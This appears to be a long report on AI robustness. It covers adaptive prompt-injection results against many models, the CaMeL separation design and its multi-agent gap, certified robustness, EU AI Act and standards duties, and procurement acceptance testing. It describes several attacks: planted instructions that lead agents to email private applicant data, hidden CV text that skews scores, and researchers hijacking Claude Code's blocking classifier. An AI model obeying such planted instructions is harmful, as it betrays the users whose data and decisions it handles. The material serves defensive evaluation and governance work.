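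Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model. It resisted attacks in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries and in 66% at the full budget of 320. At the full budget, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10% of scenarios and three leading open models in 1% each. If every query against Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of success, the attackers' 13% success rate after 150 queries would have grown to about 26% after 320. It was actually 34%, which suggests that the attackers learned from their failures, although with 100 scenarios the difference could be chance.

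In these results, Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker as well as the target. When three weaker Gemini models attacked it in the same comparison, they never broke it within 150 queries. A model's robustness can therefore decline without any change to the model, because attackers get access to a better model.

The harmless goals probably made the attacker's job easier, because a model might refuse to delete files or send money even after falling for an injection. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to separate a model's resistance to injection from its ability to recognize harm. They also argue that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful sequence. They conclude that developers should not rely on model training alone.

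Anthropic's own adaptive test also found many weaknesses. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. The attacker succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1, and in 18 when detectors were switched on. Without detectors, it succeeded in only seven against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, so more capable models are not always more robust. Anthropic cautions that real attackers can't usually practise on their exact target.

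In February 2026, by contrast, VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment. The tests differ too much to rank the two models, but they show that zero successful attacks in one test is weak evidence that a model will resist the next attacker.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of adaptation most directly. They started with real injections and let an attacker revise them, testing seven agents on the same 1,024 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which an attack succeeded, first with the original injection and then within 64 attempts. The last two columns split the adapted attacks into those that only had to change the agent's answer and those that had to change something else, such as a file or a message.

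| Model running the agent | Original attack | Adapted attack | Adapted: change the answer | Adapted: change something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
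| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

Results on the original attacks barely predicted results on the adapted ones. The original attacks succeeded about 0.5% of the time against both Kimi K2 and GPT-5.5, but adapted attacks succeeded on nearly every task against Kimi K2 and on about two-thirds against GPT-5.5. Several of the models tested were already old at the time of the study, and the attacker could reset the agent and try again after every failure, so the highest figures don't describe the newest products in ordinary use.

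### Weaknesses that models share

An organisation can try to compensate for one model's weaknesses by adding a second model from another company, which works best if the two fail on different inputs. In *BrowseSafe++*, attackers broke all seven agents on 284 of the 1,024 tasks (27.73%). If the failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about 12%, the product of the seven attack success rates.

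Attackers broke Claude Sonnet 5, the most robust agent, on about 314 tasks, and on roughly 90% of those they also broke the other six agents. This overlap could not have been much larger, because it can't exceed the rate at which attackers broke Sonnet 5. Replacing a weak model with Sonnet 5 would have helped a great deal, but using one of the other models as a backup for Sonnet 5 would have helped little.

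The attacker revised its text separately for each agent, so these figures show that the same tasks were vulnerable but not that the same wording worked on every agent. Some evidence suggests that wording carries over too. Anthropic found that browser attacks generated by testing Opus 4.7 still worked on newer Claude models that had no additional safeguards.

### Why prompt injection may never be fully fixed

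Engineers have largely solved a similar problem in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping commands separate from data, so the database never runs the attacker's text as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent remedy. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. The developer's instructions and the stranger's document are both part of this sequence, and the model has no built-in way to tell them apart. Training, detection and marking data as data all try to add that distinction.

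Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone who lacks its privileges can trick it into using them on that person's behalf. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a cure. If the remaining risk is too high for a system, that system may not be a good use for a language model.

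Models have no built-in boundary, but that doesn't prove that training can never create a reliable one. David C allows for this by calling it "very possible" that complete mitigation will never come. A learned boundary could in principle become so dependable that it works as well as a built-in one in practice, and falling attack success rates on fixed tests are some evidence of progress. But results from adaptive attacks are better evidence of what a determined attacker can do, and for now they support the NCSC's advice.

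### Moving the boundary outside the model

The NCSC's argument is about what happens inside a prompt. Developers could still put the boundary in the surrounding software, as David C recommends. The simplest way is to reduce a model's permissions to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what that stranger could do. This is very secure but rules out much of what people want an assistant for.

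CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to keep more of the usefulness. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, both explain how it works. Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes and wants it sent to a colleague:

1. A planning model reads the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, summarises them and emails the summary to the colleague.
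2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools, so a hidden instruction can't make it send or delete anything.
4. The interpreter stores the summary with a tag that records where the information came from and who may see it.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. It might, for example, refuse to email text from private notes to someone who has no right to read them.

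As with the email assistant that fixes its steps in advance, a planted instruction can't add a new action. Engineers call this property control-flow integrity. An ordinary permission lets an agent send email without checking whether it contains private data, whereas CaMeL can use its tags to check.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) assumes the worst case of the NCSC's premise, that the quarantined model might do anything. For one example plan, it contains a machine-checked proof that an agent with CaMeL-style tags stays secure whatever that model returns. An organisation can therefore block a particular harmful action completely even if the NCSC is right that the model is confusable. The guarantee depends on the interpreter, the tags and the policy being correct, but engineers can inspect those.

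Organisations can also use the design with models they didn't build. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so it works even when nobody can inspect or retrain the model. This removes some of the difficulty for buyers when only the developer has that access.

CaMeL's main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tried it with five models on a set of industrial tasks, success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points. The planner has to write its program before seeing what any tool returns, and stronger models seem to be better at this. The drop may therefore shrink as models improve, although five models are too few to be sure.

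### Where CaMeL's guarantee ends

CaMeL protects a single agent, and the protection can disappear when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The agent in charge correctly handled the database text as data, but then included it in its instructions to the agent that sends messages. Every agent worked as designed, but the messaging agent treated everything it received as trusted, so it followed an instruction planted in the text and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

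The researchers closed the gap by giving the agents a separate channel for data. In a test with 949 attacked tasks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the new channel. For GPT-5.5, the rate was already zero without CaMeL or the new channel. The researchers attributed this to the attacks used in the test, not to immunity.

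CaMeL is also harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through the screen. A command such as "send email" has an obvious meaning that a policy can check, but a click at certain coordinates could have almost any effect. The planner can't see the screen, so it must prepare for pop-ups, error messages and other surprises. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that such plans needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for simpler agents.

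They report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models. This figure counts a task as completed if the agent succeeds in any of five attempts. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 62 within five attempts but only 31 on the first. It also used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

An attacker could no longer add steps to the plan, but a misleading page could still affect which of the prepared steps the agent took. Foerster and colleagues showed that this could lead an agent to a malicious website, and two methods of cross-checking what was on the screen did not reliably prevent it. Their tests did not include CaMeL's security policies, which they think are difficult to apply to clicks.

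Separating instructions from data works only when the user's request determines what the agent should do. If a user asks an assistant to carry out whatever a document says, the actions depend on the document, so no plan written beforehand can contain them.

Another limit is that blocking actions doesn't help when the harm is in the answer itself. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model that scores it to approve the application. The model has to read the CV and the recruiter wants a score, so there is no forbidden action to block. CaMeL could stop the software from emailing the CV to a stranger, but it couldn't stop the hidden sentence from affecting the score.

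The results for Claude Sonnet 5 in *BrowseSafe++* suggest that this limit matters in practice. Attackers succeeded on 40.6% of tasks when they only had to change the model's answer, and on 7.9% when they had to change something else. Restricting permissions is most useful against the second kind of attack, which the best models already resist better.

### Proving that an answer cannot change

Researchers can sometimes prove that no change to an input below a stated size will alter a model's output. This is called certified robustness. One common method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the original image can't alter enough of the classifications to overturn it.

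Suppose the noise follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and the leading answer wins a share p of the votes, where p is more than half. The answer can't change if the alteration to the image is smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal curve lies. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

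If pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 99%, the limit is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Faint changes spread across the whole image can fall below this limit. But turning a single colour pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, for a total size of √3, or about 1.73, so the proof doesn't cover that change.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because about 300 noisy copies must all get the same answer to give 95% confidence that p is at least 99%. The noise usually makes the classifier less accurate. The proof shows that the answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. A paragraph planted in a document is not a small change in this sense, so the proof does not cover the usual kind of prompt injection.

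### Distribution shift

Certified robustness doesn't help much with distribution shift either, because a new scanner or a different group of patients can change the whole image by far more than the certified limit. The usual remedy is to train on more varied data. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues recently tested their detector on the same web pages in different formats, which gives an indication of how much this helps.

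Although the detector had trained on all the text formats, it wrongly flagged 7.40% of clean pages in Markdown, more than five times its rate in HTML. Models without this training sometimes did much worse when the format changed. For example, GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, was 78.43 on its best text format and 37.53 on screenshots of the same pages.

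The attacks also changed over time. Attacks that try to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% of the distinct injections collected in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. In 2026, 133 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal first appeared in the data. A developer can retrain a detector on new examples, but only if somebody keeps collecting them, so here the technical fix depends on a lifecycle practice.

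Permission limits are less useful against distribution shift than against prompt injection. When the image classifier for trauma patients wrongly flagged 30 in 100 unaffected older patients, it was doing its intended job badly, so there was no unauthorised action for software to block. Software could refuse to classify images from patients outside the age range in the training data, but those patients would then need another way to get a diagnosis. A check like this also works only for differences that somebody has thought to record. For unexpected ones, the system itself has to detect that an image is unfamiliar, and it can get that wrong too.

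## What do laws, frameworks and standards require for robustness?

No technical fix stops every attack or covers every change in the data, so lawmakers and standards bodies have to decide how much robustness to demand and how a firm should demonstrate it. Some requirements concern process, such as keeping a written risk plan. Others call for a test, and a few call for a result, meaning that the system must perform to some level. A firm can often meet a process requirement without changing its AI system.

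### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or an AI component in a medical device. Its main rule on robustness, *Article 15* (European Commission), requires these systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

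Article 15 treats accidents and attacks separately. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, must take technical and organisational measures for this, and may use backups or fail-safe plans. The system must also resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider's technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model err. Such inputs seem to include prompt injection.

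Other articles surround this duty with process. Suppose a company sells software that scores CVs, and applicants can raise their scores by hiding a sentence in white text. Under the Act, the company would have to do the following:

1. **Manage the risk (Article 9).** The company identifies hidden text as a foreseeable misuse and estimates the harm. It must reduce the risk through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and give users the information and training they need. The residual risk must be acceptable.
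2. **Test the system (also Article 9).** It tests the software against measures and thresholds that it has set beforehand to suit the intended purpose.
3. **Reach an appropriate level of robustness (Article 15).** It also has to tell buyers, under Article 13, what level it tested and what could reduce it.
4. **Run a quality management system (Article 17).** This consists of written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reporting and responsibility.
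5. **Monitor the system after sale (Article 72).** The company collects and analyses data on performance, and uses it to update the risk assessment. If the software no longer complies, the company must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

Article 9 prioritizes design changes over procedures, as system-safety engineers do. For example, a company that could feasibly strip hidden text from every CV couldn't just warn recruiters to look out for strange scores.

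### What applies now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed most of these duties by 12 to 16 months, partly because the supporting standards were late.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | February 2025 (weakened in July 2026) |
| Adversarial testing and cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 |
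| Safeguards against generating sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Risk management, robustness and quality management for high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

No provider therefore has to comply with Article 15 yet. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and selling one unit before then also exempts later units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption could discourage technical fixes, because a provider that redesigns a fragile system to make it more robust may have to meet all the high-risk duties at once.

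Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects to the amendment for a different reason. Raposo thinks the high-risk duties are excessive and that the amendment gives the EU more time without making them lighter.

The rule on sexual images, which took effect in December 2026, resembles a robustness requirement. It covers general image generators as well as those built to make such images. If users can foreseeably and repeatedly get these images from a system without significant technical modification, the provider may not market it without "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". Examples in the regulation's preamble include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, restricting use and detecting abuse. The measures must match the state of the art and take account of foreseeable ways around them, and the provider must correct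 misuse that it observes or that others report. Because the rule requires both technical measures and other safeguards, suspending abusive accounts would probably not be enough by itself.

### The quality standard came before the robustness standard

Article 15 doesn't specify how to measure robustness or what score is good enough. Much of that detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to follow them, but those that do get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume they have met the legal duties the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption applies only once the Commission has reviewed a published standard and had it cited in the EU's Official Journal.

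CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies in charge, adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard for the EU AI Act, on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*). A catalogue entry from around the time of its approval listed it as not harmonised, so following it did not yet give a presumption of conformity with the Act (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*).

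The standards on risk management and cybersecurity were still in development in July, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the standard's publication date. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft contains objective criteria for judging whether a security measure is adequate. These would give Article 15 some of the detail it lacks.

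Work on robustness standards is further behind. A joint standard for accuracy and robustness was started in May 2025, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from DIN, Germany's standards body. DIN now lists a separate part on robustness that was started on 4 August 2026, probably after the committee split the joint standard. In the meantime, providers can consult a legally non-binding robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

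A provider could therefore have an approved way to show that its quality procedures comply before it has one for robustness. A system that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 where the two overlap, but this doesn't cover faults or distribution shift.

To speed up standards development, CEN and CENELEC will skip the final vote on a draft if it gets enough support at the comment stage, and will leave the comments for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The first version could therefore keep a weakness that a commenter has already pointed out. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of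 EU standards for AI* (2026).

### NIST, ISO and ETSI

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is voluntary, but a buyer can require it in a contract. It has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify the system's uses and risks), measure (assess those risks) and manage (decide which risks to treat first). When measuring risks, the organisation should evaluate the system's security and resilience and document the results. It should also show that the residual risk is within a tolerance it sets itself.

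ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, set objectives, assess and treat its risks, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An outside auditor can then certify the system, but the certificate doesn't cover how well any particular product performs. Whether certified firms build better products would have to be tested separately.

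ISO/IEC 24029 covers tests for neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues explain that its first part surveys three approaches: measuring how far performance drops on altered inputs, proving mathematically that an output cannot change, and relying on experiments and expert judgement. The second part covers proofs, and a draft third part sets out how to use statistical methods. Tamponi and colleagues criticise the series for treating all neural networks alike, whatever their design or use, and for omitting other kinds of AI.

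ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, has published a baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to retirement. Organisations must include AI threats in their security training, and developers must have systems security-tested before release. An AI system must have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. An assessor can check this system-design safeguard by inspecting the permissions.

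| Document | Process | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Quality management and monitoring after sale | Testing against thresholds set beforehand | An appropriate level of robustness and resistance to attack |
| NIST framework | Policies, roles and risk treatment | Evaluation of security and resilience | Residual risk within the organisation's own tolerance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk assessment, audits and management review | Checks that the organisation defines | No set level of robustness |
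| ISO/IEC 24029 | Little | Methods for assessing neural networks | No general pass mark |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security training | Security testing before release | Permissions no wider than needed |

### Complying without improving the system

The AI Act's rule on staff training is purely a process requirement. Since July 2026, Article 4 has required providers and the organisations that use their systems to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff, but explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. The company with the CV software could comply by running a yearly course and keeping the attendance list, while applicants continue to raise their scores with hidden text.

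A requirement to test gives the company information but may not oblige it to act on the results. The NIST framework's clause on security and resilience calls for the company to evaluate these properties and document the evaluation. If the company found that hidden-text attacks succeeded in 40 of 100 trials and recorded the result, it would have done what that clause describes, although other parts of the framework call for treating the risk.

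Article 9 of the AI Act is stricter because providers must set their threshold before the test, but they still choose the threshold themselves. If eight of 100 attacks succeed against each of two products, a provider with a limit of 10% passes and one with a limit of 5% fails, even though their products are equally robust.

Under Article 15, on the other hand, the system itself has to resist attack, so neither a training course nor a test report is enough. This is hard to check without an agreed level of robustness. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, includes a yes-or-no item on whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". The answer can be "yes" even if the system did badly in the tests, so the duty to make a system resist attack can end up being treated as a duty to keep records.

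### Is the law too vague?

Tamponi and colleagues call Article 15 vague because it sets only general objectives, without metrics or thresholds. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that it also contains two different standards. An "appropriate" level of robustness might mean catching most hidden text at a reasonable cost, while "as resilient as possible" could mean paying ten times as much to catch a little more. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 together with Articles 8 and 9, which refer to the state of the art and accept some residual risk, so the Act can't demand complete protection. This reading still doesn't establish a minimum level of robustness.

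Even a percentage would be ambiguous without a description of the attacker, because a provider could truthfully report either the attack success rate for one attempt or the much higher rate for 100 attempts. A useful standard would have to specify the number of attempts and whether the attacker can revise the attack.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned standards will be this specific. The Commission asked for concrete, verifiable specifications, with at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. However, a report from its own research centre recommended a small number of general requirements for all sectors that should be clear enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues think doing both is hardly feasible, and warn that general wording could lead to superficial compliance.

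The argument for general wording is that fixed thresholds go out of date quickly and don't suit every use. With a legal limit of 3%, for example, Claude Opus 5 would have passed Gray Swan's prompt-injection test before Gray Swan enlarged it and failed afterwards. A single limit would also be a poor fit for both a children's video filter and a shoplifting detector, because different errors matter in each.

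Tamponi and colleagues accept much of this, and propose layered standards instead of a single threshold. General standards would define terms and principles. Sector standards would list the disturbances a system is likely to encounter, with suitable tests and remedies. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of current methods and benchmarks, where providers could add what they had learned without waiting for the next official update.

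This answers the objection about ageing better than a number written into law would, but it requires much more work from bodies that already missed their original deadline of April 2025 for the general standards. The July 2026 amendment moves the EU some way towards sector rules, mainly to reduce overlap. It transfers AI in machinery to the machinery law and lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where other product laws protect people equally well.

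### Governance activity and risk reduction

Even a clear framework only helps if it changes what an organisation does. Simons and Broniatowski (2026) examined this for the NIST framework in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four roles at a lender: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the person responsible for the system.

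Each role dealt with a conventional model that scores loan risk and a language-model assistant that helps staff assess applications. The three problems were a poorly justified refusal, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff coming to rely on the system in unintended ways. A language model scored the 120 answers, five for each combination of role, system and problem.

The scoring separated governance activity, governance value and risk reduction. Governance activity includes policies, dashboards, reviews and documents. It has governance value if it helps the organisation notice problems, make decisions or make corrections. To count as risk reduction, it must also make harm less likely or less severe through a specific mechanism.

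All 120 answers turned the framework into sensible work for the role, but only 57 earned full marks for governance value and only 22 for plausible risk reduction. All 30 of the top executives' answers earned full marks for governance value, compared with 3 of 30 from the people responsible for the systems, who could see problems but often lacked the authority to act. Full marks for risk reduction were more common for the scoring model (17 of 60 answers) than for the assistant (5 of 60). None of the 20 answers about staff relying on the assistant in unintended ways earned full marks for risk reduction.

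These scores are for simulated answers, so they don't show how often real organisations reduce risk. The scoring rules rewarded a connection to authority, which gave executives a built-in advantage. Every answer used the NIST framework, so the study can't show whether the framework helped. None of the problems involved an attack, but the distinction between governance activity and risk reduction is still useful for robustness. For the CV company, a dashboard of suspicious scores is governance activity, and it is more useful when it reaches a manager who can suspend the software. The risk falls when somebody removes the hidden text or stops using the scores.

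### Frameworks that require the fix cannot replace it

Following a recognised framework can't replace a technical fix that the framework itself requires. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attack, the rule on sexual images requires technical safety measures, and ETSI's standard requires limited permissions. Even compliance with the EU's draft quality management standard depends on the product, because "quality" in it means compliance with the whole AI Act, as adamleonsmith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the draft.

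ISO/IEC 42001 avoids the circularity because it does not require a particular level of robustness. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a product is robust.

Article 15 of the AI Act leaves some room for substitution. It allows organisational measures against faults, so a hospital's backup procedure could compensate for a scanner model that sometimes stops working. It is less flexible about attacks, where it calls for technical solutions. The standard for what is appropriate also depends on the state of the art, so the legal requirement should rise as engineers find better fixes.

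If no adequate fix exists, Article 9 still requires the residual risk to be acceptable. The provider must then add other controls, narrow the system's use or keep it off the market. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including hiring, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, without an outside assessor.

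## What can a buyer secure through procurement?

Providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, but no one has to buy those systems. Before signing a contract, a buyer can ask for evidence, test the product and set conditions, and a vendor that wants the sale has a reason to agree. Kroll's warning that a company can't buy responsible AI concerns the staff and oversight needed around a system. A buyer can still get a more robust product if a vendor sells one, and can secure the rights it will need when that product fails.

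The US federal government has set out in unusual detail how its agencies should buy AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) gives instructions for each stage of a purchase, from planning to the end of the contract. Russell Vought, who heads the White House budget office, issued the memo, which officials usually call M-25-22. It has applied to new AI contracts since the end of September 2025, except those for national security systems.

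In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, added a standard contract clause for large language models. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing rules, so it could take effect on 19 October before formal rulemaking.

### Defining the use

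A benefits office might want an assistant that reads emails from claimants, looks up their files and drafts replies. Under M-25-22, the office must bring together a team with varied expertise, list the potential risks and identify the uses it can reasonably foresee. It must also judge whether any use is "high-impact", which includes uses where the AI's output is the main basis for a decision about someone's access to a government service. If one is, the contract must require further risk-management practices.

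At this stage, someone should ask what the assistant has to withstand. Its emails come from strangers, any of whom could plant an instruction. Some emails will contain scanned handwriting or be in languages that are rare in the vendor's training data. The office can also decide what the assistant needs to be able to do. If staff will send the replies themselves, the office can order an assistant that can't send email, which removes more risk for the money than most later steps.

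A buyer can only do this if it knows it is buying AI. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, describes maintenance-tracking software that GSA bought, in which the vendor had included a chatbot GSA had not asked for. M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, so a buyer could receive an AI feature in office software without taking any of these steps. GSA's clause narrows this gap because it expressly covers document and productivity tools that use language models.

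### Comparing products

A buyer can probably improve robustness most through its choice of product. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a public competition in which the attack success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. If those rates held for its own emails, the benefits office could cut the attack success rate by a factor of 17 by choosing the most robust model instead of the least robust, without adding any procedure.

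Test results may not carry over to real use, so Vought tells agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to those of real use and to test the products on offer as far as practicable before awarding a contract. An agency can also start with small purchases. Officials running Maven, a military system that analyses images to identify possible targets, told GAO that they gave small contracts to several AI vendors and tested the results before committing to larger purchases.

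Testing with its own data gives a buyer an advantage over the vendor when the concern is distribution shift. The benefits office has years of old emails, including scanned and handwritten ones, and knows how its staff dealt with them. A buyer doesn't need many cases to spot a serious problem. The image classifier raised many false alarms among older trauma patients, and a test on 100 unaffected people of that age would have revealed the problem.

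The office has no such advantage against attackers. Its old emails contain few or no prompt injections, and the next attacker can write one that differs from any the office has collected.

### An acceptance test with no successful attacks

An acceptance test is one that a product must pass before the buyer accepts or deploys it. A vendor may offer the results of an existing test, which can look better than they are. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether to block risky actions, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack it. According to Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the testers used 72 prompt-injection scenarios kept from Anthropic, and none of their 720 attempts succeeded.

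How low a success rate does this establish? With n independent attempts and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, or more exactly:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 720, the bound is 0.42%. But the testers ran each of the 72 scenarios ten times, and repeat runs of the same scenario may add little information. If each scenario always gives the same outcome, there are only 72 independent trials, so n is 72 and the bound is 4.1%, about ten times higher.

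The right bound probably lies between these figures. Survey statisticians adjust for repeated measurements by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ were 0.5, the 720 attempts would count as about 131 independent ones, and the bound would be about 2.3%. A buyer who can run 720 attempts therefore learns more from 720 different scenarios than from 72 scenarios run ten times each.

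Suppose the benefits office wants to be 95% confident that planted emails succeed in fewer than 1% of scenarios. It would need to run at least 299 independent scenarios without a single planted email succeeding, so a perfect score on 72 would not be enough. Only about 22% of products with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass such a test. The office can be fairer to vendors, at the same level of confidence, by running more scenarios and allowing one or two successes.

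| Successes allowed | Scenarios needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

In every row, a product with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing.

The office should also check how the test is scored, because the scoring method can greatly change the result. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recorded runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when an attack counted as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, but 1.2% when scoring was based on what the agent had actually done with the tool. For the benefits office, the first method would count an email reply to the right claimant as a successful attack, merely because the attacker had also wanted the assistant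 to send an email.

Testing mistakes can also make a product look safer than it is. The same paper describes a defect that removed 91% of the attacks before they reached the agent, though each one was still counted as an attempt. There is no evidence that this happened in the Claude Code test. If it had, only about 65 of the 720 attempts would have been real, and the bound would rise to about 4.5% even if all 65 were independent.

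An adaptive attacker may exceed both the 0.4% and 4% figures, because a fixed set of attacks measures robustness only to what *AutoPI* (2026) calls a "frozen distribution". A security researcher later reported success rates of 60% to 80% against auto mode in small, targeted trials, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. The researcher said Anthropic replied that auto mode relies on a best-effort classifier and is "not a security guarantee".

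That reply matters to a buyer because a test result in a product announcement is not a promise. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* compares auto mode with an average user clicking through permission requests, which is a much lower standard than resisting a determined attacker. A buyer that needs stronger protection must get a written commitment to it or arrange its own.

The benefits office could hire people to attack the assistant and let them revise each attack, say up to 100 times per scenario. But if the office insisted that no attack succeed, it would probably reject every capable product, given how often adaptive attacks have worked against even the best models. It would do better to use the results to decide what the assistant may do. If testers can hijack the assistant in a third of scenarios, the office should assume that real attackers will sometimes hijack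 it too, and should take away any power that would be dangerous when they do.

Those limits make better pass-or-fail conditions than a success rate. An engineer can check whether the assistant has any way to send email, or whether it can open only the file of the claimant who wrote in, and these checks don't depend on which attacks the testers thought of. Willison, a software developer who has long written about prompt injection, reached a similar conclusion after reading Anthropic's results. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and meanwhile looked for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

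### What goes into the contract

A test before purchase covers one version of a product at one time. To test it again, the buyer needs rights in the contract, and the requirements for these in M-25-22 are fairly strict. The agency must be able to evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, using data it has chosen. The data should resemble what the system handles in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs for the evaluation. If the agency lets the vendor do the testing, it must demand results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, where practicable.

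Keeping the test data secret prevents a vendor from training its model to pass. This is harder if the vendor hosts the model, because the agency has to send its test cases to the vendor's computers. M-25-22 helps by requiring contracts to forbid vendors from training commercially available AI on the agency's non-public data without its consent. It also suggests that agencies consider testing on their own networks. An agency that can neither secure that contract term nor test on its own network should probably write new cases for each test.

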